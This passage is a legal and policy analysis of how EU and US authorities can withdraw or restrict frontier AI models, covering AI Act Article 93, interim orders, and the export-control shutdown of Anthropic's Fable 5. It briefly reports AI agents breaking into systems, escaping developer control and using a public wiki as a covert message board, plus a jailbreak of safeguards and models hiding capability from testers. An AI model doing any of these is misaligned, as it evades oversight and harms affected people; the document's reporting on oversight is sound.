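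Unlike Article 79, Article 93 sets no deadline for the provider to act, and the Commission has no power to step in if the provider does nothing. But Article 79 always requires an evaluation first, and a national measure initially covers one country, with other member states and the Commission able to object. The Commission's request would cover the whole EU at once. Suppose a companion chatbot built on another company's model manipulates lonely users into spending money they do not have. A national authority can act against the chatbot in its own country, but if the fault lies in the model, other products built on it will keep running, and the authority can only ask the Commission for help under Article 88.

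The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but does not seem to have changed Article 93. While lawmakers were still negotiating the Omnibus, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The European Commission's later consolidated text of the Act labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 93 has no such label.

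The amended Act expands the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. According to Mondaq, the office has exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own model, and over those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75a allows it to inspect the premises of these systems' providers and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 contain no inspection power for models. The AI Office could therefore visit a company to investigate its chatbot, but would have to rely on documents and remote access to investigate the underlying model.

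This may give the Commission a second way to act against a company that makes both a model and a system built on it. The 2024 version of Article 75 gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. If the amended version does the same, the office could require the company to withdraw its chatbot under Article 79, within that article's deadline. API customers could still use the model, so this would be narrower than withdrawing the model and perhaps easier to defend.

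### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office began enforcement with a small staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The two figures count slightly different jobs, but the gap is large. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. Staffing matters for Article 93 because mitigation measures under point (b) depend on an evaluation, which needs people to carry it out. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing models. According to Cornelißen, it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

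The Commission had begun talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins before its powers took effect, as Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents model providers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August. This fits with Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, which reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August must therefore be wrong.

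The sources also disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, whereas Virkkunen's figures are about 20 for copyright and about ten for safety. Her figures come from the Commission and roughly match Borak's total. Nemko Digital reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems, the access that outside evaluators receive, and what providers do with the evaluators' recommendations. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients.

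On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalls and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He would not say when OpenAI had filed its report on an earlier incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The date matters because a late report would itself infringe Article 55, which requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

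According to the European Commission's page on the scientific panel, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on models that had escaped their developers' control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) summarised the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not independently confirm it. By this account, the AI Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, so it had sent formal requests.

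It is an open question whether the Act covers models during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies could reply that a model's escape does not place it on the market.

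The word "investigating" may also have been premature. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying that all the companies had answered the first set and that her staff were still analysing the replies. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations, which suggests it had not yet formally opened one.

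By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any request under Article 93, whether for a withdrawal or a milder measure. It could have begun a structured dialogue privately, since the article does not require an announcement. Its newest step under the AI Act concerned AI systems rather than models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. On the same day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

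## How quickly the Commission could act, by ordinary and urgent procedure

The AI Act sets no timetable for withdrawing a model. The Commission set out part of the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers the testing of models and the proceedings that can end in a fine. An implementing regulation is a law the Commission makes itself to settle the details of an act passed by the EU's legislators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

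Most of the regulation's time limits concern fines. To fine a provider, the Commission must open proceedings, send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer and give access to its file. A request under Article 93 requires none of these steps. Article 5(2) of the regulation lets the Commission use its other powers over model providers before it opens proceedings, and the preamble expressly mentions requesting measures at that stage.

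Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission must normally give the model provider at least ten working days to comment. This rule comes from Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, whose procedural rights also apply to model providers. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Testing the model

An evaluation would probably be the slowest part of the ordinary procedure, and the regulation sets no time limit for it. The Commission begins the evaluation with a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline for providing it. Access can include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach.

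The list caused the most argument when the Commission consulted on a draft in March and April 2026. BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, wanted the weights removed, arguing that they are a target for thieves and that controlled access through an API would be enough. It added that a model may run on a cloud company's machines, and the provider may have no right to let officials in. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Uuk (2026) welcomed the list, arguing that testers who can only send a model questions may miss deliberate underperformance and that a clear list reduces the risk of long legal battles over access. The final text keeps the list but adds that the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

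The Commission can save some time in hiring outside testers by appointing members of its scientific panel directly or choosing experts from a standing list. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, objected that the panel might first raise an alarm about a model and then supply the people who test it.

### Proceedings for a fine

The draft gave providers 14 days to answer preliminary findings, as the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission set the final minimum at 21 days. It kept the 50-page limit on answers and did not add the oral hearing that BSA requested.

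A provider can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets redacted copies of the documents cited in the findings, while a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file. The restriction to outside advisers, which Rijo reported from the October draft, was therefore already law for providers of models.

Article 6(2) of the regulation partly fills the gap in Article 93 on broken commitments by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a provider does not keep its commitments. The draft allowed reopening "at any time", according to PPC Land (2026). The final text drops those words but still does not limit the grounds for reopening.

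### The urgent route

Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order temporary measures, called interim measures, before it opens proceedings for a fine. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The order must be urgently needed because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must have found prima facie (on initial evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act.

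The threshold for damage is fairly low. The harm need not have happened yet and, unlike in competition law, it need not be irreparable. CCIA Europe wanted to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the final text does not. The Commission would still have to explain why it could not wait the ten working days that an ordinary request normally takes.

The need to show an infringement could cause more difficulty. A dangerous model does not prove that its provider broke a rule. If a provider tested its model thoroughly, did not foresee what it did and reported the incident promptly, the Commission would have to argue that the incident itself shows inadequate safety work, which is a weak basis for an urgent order. Article 93 does not mention an infringement as a condition for withdrawal, so the Commission may be able to use the ordinary procedure when it cannot use the urgent one.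 The need to show an infringement also causes difficulty with models released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission could reasonably apply Article 5(3) to a model already on sale. The article refers to "preventing" a model from being made available, which might seem to cover only new releases, but the Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system in almost the same words. Uuk asked for explicit confirmation of this reading and did not get it. The power to order a recall is less certain, since the article does not mention recalls, although the word "including" leaves room for other measures.

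Uuk also called it arbitrary that the Commission can use this power only before it opens proceedings, because officials may discover a serious danger halfway through an investigation. They would then have to rely on Article 93. The rule also gives the Commission a strange incentive to delay opening a case so that it can still use the power. The article does not specify how long an interim order lasts or whether it continues once proceedings begin.

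CCIA Europe complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard and asked the Commission to add the safeguards in Article 18 of the 2019 regulation. Article 94 of the AI Act already applies those safeguards to model providers, so the omission probably matters less than the association feared.

### Does the AI Act allow interim orders?

CCIA Europe's main objection was that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators had not granted. An implementing regulation can only carry out the act it is based on. The Commission based this one on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither mentions interim measures. CCIA Europe added that the AI Act and the 2019 regulation allow such orders only against AI systems, and asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3). The wording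 of Article 5(3) supports the main objection, because an order made before proceedings open is hard to describe as an arrangement for conducting them.

Uuk defended the power with the precautionary principle, under which EU authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. He also argued that a fault in one model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it. Both are good reasons for the Commission to have the power, but they do not show that the AI Act grants it.

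The Commission has a stronger reply under Article 93. If it can already ask for a model's withdrawal without an evaluation, Article 5(3) may simply set out how it does so in an emergency, under stricter conditions. A provider would answer that Article 93 provides for requests, not the orders covered by Article 5(3), and that the Commission did not cite Article 93 as a legal basis.

The Commission could also rely on *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise have been ineffective. But the Commission's power over AI models is less clear than its power to end infringements was in that case. EU legislators have since written interim measures into competition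 law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, so a court might treat their absence from the AI Act's rules on models as deliberate.

National governments seem comfortable with the regulation. A committee of member-state representatives gave a favourable opinion, and a Norwegian ministry, in its note on Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), considers it an acceptable set of procedural rules. The note describes the interim power but doesn't discuss its legal basis. The wording of Article 5(3) also barely changed after the consultation, judging by the summary of the draft in Digital Watch Observatory's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

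The objection is serious enough that a careful official would base an urgent order on both articles. Citing both would also make the order easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders. The regulation mentions daily and other periodic penalties, but only in its rules on time limits. As Uuk pointed out about the draft, neither the regulation nor the Act explains when the Commission could impose them or how high they could be.

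### The record in competition law

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission drew on precedents when it drafted the procedure. The closest precedent for interim orders is in competition law, where the Commission has rarely used them. *A rare show of force* (2026), by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, lists the cases of IMS Health in 2001, the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and Meta in 2026.

In the Meta case, the company introduced a policy in October 2025 that barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). It sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 and further ones in April, after Meta had readmitted its rivals for a fee. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, 2026, *Commission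 imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order came 187 days after the investigation opened, compared with just under four months in the Broadcom case, from June to October 2019.

This is fast by the usual standards of competition law. Kirkwood cites a study which found that ordinary investigations took almost four years on average. She also reports that the Italian and Brazilian authorities had secured exemptions from Meta's policy before the Commission opened its case.

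An order against an AI model could be quicker than the one against Meta, because the Commission would not have to show that a company dominates a market and Article 5(3) does not require formal objections. But unlike the Meta order, which restored a service, an order against a model would take one away from customers who had done nothing wrong, so officials would probably want strong evidence first. In competition cases, interim measures are rare because the standard of proof is already "fairly high", according to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*.

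The sanctions are also much weaker than in competition cases, where a company that breaks an interim order risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

### Challenging an order in court

A provider normally has two months and ten days from notification to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision. Such decisions include interim orders, decisions demanding access to a model and, if they are binding, requests under Article 93. The provider could argue, for example, that the Commission had no power to act, chose too severe a measure or failed to hear the provider. It could also challenge Article 5(3) itself in the same case. The court can also change the amount of a fine.

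A court challenge does not suspend the order, so the provider must apply separately for a suspension under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court then weighs the provider's interests against the public's. The court's president can suspend an order provisionally within days, before the Commission has replied.

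Lost sales usually do not count as irreparable harm, because money can compensate for them. A large company with several models would therefore struggle to get the order suspended, while a start-up whose only model was at stake could argue that it would go bankrupt before the court ruled on the case. Even then, the court would have to weigh the start-up's survival against the danger that led to the order.

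In a precedent that is encouraging for providers, the Commission ordered IMS Health in July 2001 to license a system for organising pharmaceutical sales data, but the court's president suspended the order the following month. Houthoff thinks this probably contributed to the Commission's reluctance to issue interim orders for nearly two decades. Meta had to comply with the interim order against it by 16 June 2026, but its law firm, Slaughter and May, dates Meta's appeal to August. A judgment in that appeal could show how strictly the court reviews interim orders in fast-moving AI markets, although the case concerns competition law.

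### A worked example

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, AI agents running on a model sold in the EU break into a Dutch logistics company and steal customer data. The provider traces the attack to its model the same day. The provider released the model in 2026, so the AI Act's duties already apply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting such an incident. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic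 and Google have signed the code. Meta has not, as Soares notes, so these deadlines do not bind it.

In this example the first report is due on 6 February. If it reveals that the provider released the model even though its own tests had shown the agents breaking out of their restrictions, the Commission will have its first evidence that the provider failed to reduce a known risk.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What sets the date |
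|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Incident | Assumption |
| 6 February | First report due | Deadline in the Code |
| 8 February | AI Office sends questions and warns the provider that it may act | Estimate |
| 19 February | Interim order, without a prior hearing | Estimate, no legal minimum |
| 23 February | Earliest Article 93 request after a normal hearing | Legal minimum of ten working days from the warning |
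| 26 February | Provider must comply with the interim order | Estimate, based on the five working days Meta had |
| 29 April | Last day to challenge the interim order | Legal deadline |
| Mid-May | Article 93 request, if the Commission gathers information as slowly as in 2026 | Estimate |
| September | Article 93 request after a full evaluation | Estimate |
| 2028 or later | Fine | Estimate, including the legal minimum of 21 days for observations |

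The mid-May estimate is based on the 74 days between the Commission's first questions to providers in August 2026 and its second set in November. On 11 October it was still reviewing the first replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But the August questions were general and went to many companies at once, and the AI Office would presumably move faster with one company after a known attack. The September date is a looser guess, because the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92 that could serve as a guide.

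If the provider's report proves the danger, the interim order is only a few days faster than an ordinary request. In the table, the order comes on 19 February and the request could come on 23 February. The urgent route would save much more time if the Commission had only initial evidence and would otherwise have to spend months gathering information or testing the model.

All these dates also assume the provider knows at once that its model is responsible. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. With the same delay here, the first report would be due on 10 February. If the provider never traced the attack to its model, no deadline in the Code would start, and the Commission might first hear of the attack from the logistics company or the press.

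## Orders made under other laws: export control and data protection

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. When the Trump administration wanted two Claude models offline in June 2026, it used export-control law, which is meant to keep goods and know-how with military uses from certain foreign recipients. Regulators in other countries have blocked AI services under privacy and telecommunications law. These laws were not written for AI models, so an authority using one has to present its concern about a model as something the law covers, such as an export or a misuse of personal data.

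### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

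On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was an unlikely complainant because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

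Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that until further notice the company needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

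Legally, the letter imposed a licence requirement and did not order a shutdown. A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so Anthropic was still free to serve most people in the United States. Because the company could not check nationality, it responded with a worldwide withdrawal.

Some customers may not have known that they depended on the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to check whether internal tools or suppliers were sending requests to the models under another name. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted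 an allied government's work on the kind of danger that worried US officials.

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's hands-off role helped to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that there had been "significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place for certain trusted partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, but it did not extend to Fable 5.

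Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first, but only to recipients the government had approved by name, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the remaining controls and 19 days after the model went offline. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Commerce dropped the licence requirement at both stages, so the models' return did not depend on the licensing procedure set out in the original letter.

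### Two accounts of the reason

The Commerce Department did not publish or explain the letter, and the copy Bloomberg saw gave no reason for the restrictions. The fullest version of the government's case is a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the opening, in which Sacks describes conversations with people inside and outside government and sets out "what I believe to be true". His account is well informed, but it is second-hand and not an official statement of reasons.

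According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found the bypass. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable had to be serious. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it presents itself as the safety-first laboratory and, he said, had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

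Unnamed officials gave similar accounts, with one blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

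In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. It warned that applying the same standard to all providers would in effect stop them from releasing new frontier models. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. On 30 June Anthropic added that, in its own tests, several weaker models, including one of its smallest, had reproduced the disputed results.

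Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would weaken the department's case, but the claim comes from Anthropic.

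Both sides say that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before sending the letter, and that Anthropic did not withdraw it. They disagree about whether Anthropic knew enough to judge the request. An official described hours of discussion, and Politico reported several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. He evidently knew something about the bypass, but he may not have seen the evidence. It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards, as Sacks claimed, or only refused to withdraw the model while repairing them.

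Critics suspected another motive for the export order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the two were already in court. Sacks denied any connection, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order by declaring that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because other models on the market did not exceed the level of capability Mythos had set.

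Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do with controls on any model that has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defence assumes that only added danger counts. If capability alone counts, it does not matter that other models could do the same. Hoefer takes this second position seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. A rule based on capability alone would also be easier to administer, since officials would not need to know what every rival model can do. But it would cover nearly every advanced model, whereas the official who spoke to Axios seemed to be saying that Mythos was in a class of its own.

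### What Anthropic changed and agreed to

Anthropic says that the filter it trained before bringing Fable 5 back blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. But the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that Fable 5 would not answer basic biology questions.

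The company also published four commitments to the government. It would give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release. It would notify them quickly of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses.

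It is hard to tell how many of these commitments were conditions of getting the models back. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) observed that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate. US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, which left the government to decide when that had happened.

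### The legal theory

The order is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

The Act applies only if there is something to control, and Commerce treated the models as "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. The usual examples are blueprints and technical instructions. BIS normally publishes a list entry describing the controlled item so that exporters can see whether they need a licence, but no such entry was in operation for AI models. The Biden administration had created one for model weights in January 2025, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would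 not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports.

BIS can impose a licence requirement without a published entry by sending one company an is-informed letter, which informs it that a particular transaction now requires a licence. The government does not publish these letters. The department has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and they have tended to precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

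Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

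Finally, there has to be an export, such as sending an item abroad. Under the regulations' "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a Californian chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. An export order could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco. To cover ordinary users as well, Commerce had to treat typing a question into Claude and reading the answer as a release of the model.

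Each step is open to challenge. Lutnick did not identify which other items the models were necessary for, although the definition of technology depends on this. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. An order limited to the listed countries would have been easier to defend, though Anthropic already barred access from China. If Commerce wanted to control the models as an emerging technology, section 4817 appears to require consultation between agencies and public notice.

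### Is using a hosted model an export?

The most important objection is that answering questions with a model does not export it. The weights, the model's design and its source code stay on Anthropic's servers when a user gets an answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as falling outside export control. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies have relied on them for years.

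Commerce could reply that access to a language model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can distil the model by training another on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, so it would have trouble denying that answers can transfer capability. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that under the same regulations, giving a foreign person the runnable version of a program inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

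The analogy between distillation and reverse engineering is good but imperfect. Reverse engineering recovers the program, while distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, and the government cares about those abilities. Even so, the argument supports a limit on mass querying much better than a ban on a single question from a tourist.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another basis for the order. An individual answer might itself be technology if it contains information necessary for, say, building controlled hacking software. Release would then be easy to establish, because the user plainly receives the answer. But most answers contain no such information. To justify cutting off foreigners altogether, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.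 The letter also imposed the requirement on the models by name and did not mention their answers.

An order limited to the weights would have given Commerce its strongest legal position but achieved the least. It would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Although the company has never published Claude's weights, it had made Fable 5 available worldwide three days before the letter. If Commerce insists that letting someone use the model releases it, that availability supports the exemption. Other statutes are no better suited to such an order. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, for instance, but Congress has barred the government from using them to control "informational materials", which might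 include a model's answers.

The published arguments better support the critics' view that remote use is not an export under existing law. A court might still have hesitated to overrule the government on a matter of national security, but no court had the chance to decide the question.

### The lawsuit and Congress

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It told the court that it had lost its main development tool overnight and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside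 and said it would also seek a temporary block.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and other statutes. Plaintiffs in this field have little choice but to argue this way, because the 2018 Act exempts most of what the department does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A court may therefore be able to decide whether the department had the power to act, but not whether it used that power sensibly.

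Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's lawyers on 31 July, quotes one of them as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains unanswered, and a court ruling on it will be hard to get if the government also lifts future orders within a few weeks.

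Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked him twelve questions, including what tests the finding of risk was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, when the government had first raised its concerns with the developer, and whether it had asked for a voluntary pause or repair. The answers would settle much of the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial exemption, but the department has not made one public.

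A bill that the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 would give the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis for regulating remote access to controlled items. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access by a foreign person over a network, including a cloud service, from a different location than the item, if the commerce secretary determines that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had still not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

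Critics of the June order treat the bill as an admission that Commerce lacks this power today. The bill is fair evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. It would apply only to items already subject to the 2018 Act, so the department would still need to show that a model is such an item. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres. The bills introduced in Congress after the Fable 5 episode deal with AI models more directly.

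### Has Commerce used the tool again?

By early December 2026, no other AI developer was publicly known to have received an is-informed letter about a model. The government keeps these letters confidential, and the public learned of the first one from Anthropic, so a second could exist without the public knowing. A provider probably could not hide a letter that took a popular model offline.

The threat of a letter may be enough to restrict a model's release. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it was a short-term step. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI released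 the model more widely in July. It did not have to withdraw the model, because the government had become involved before the launch. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

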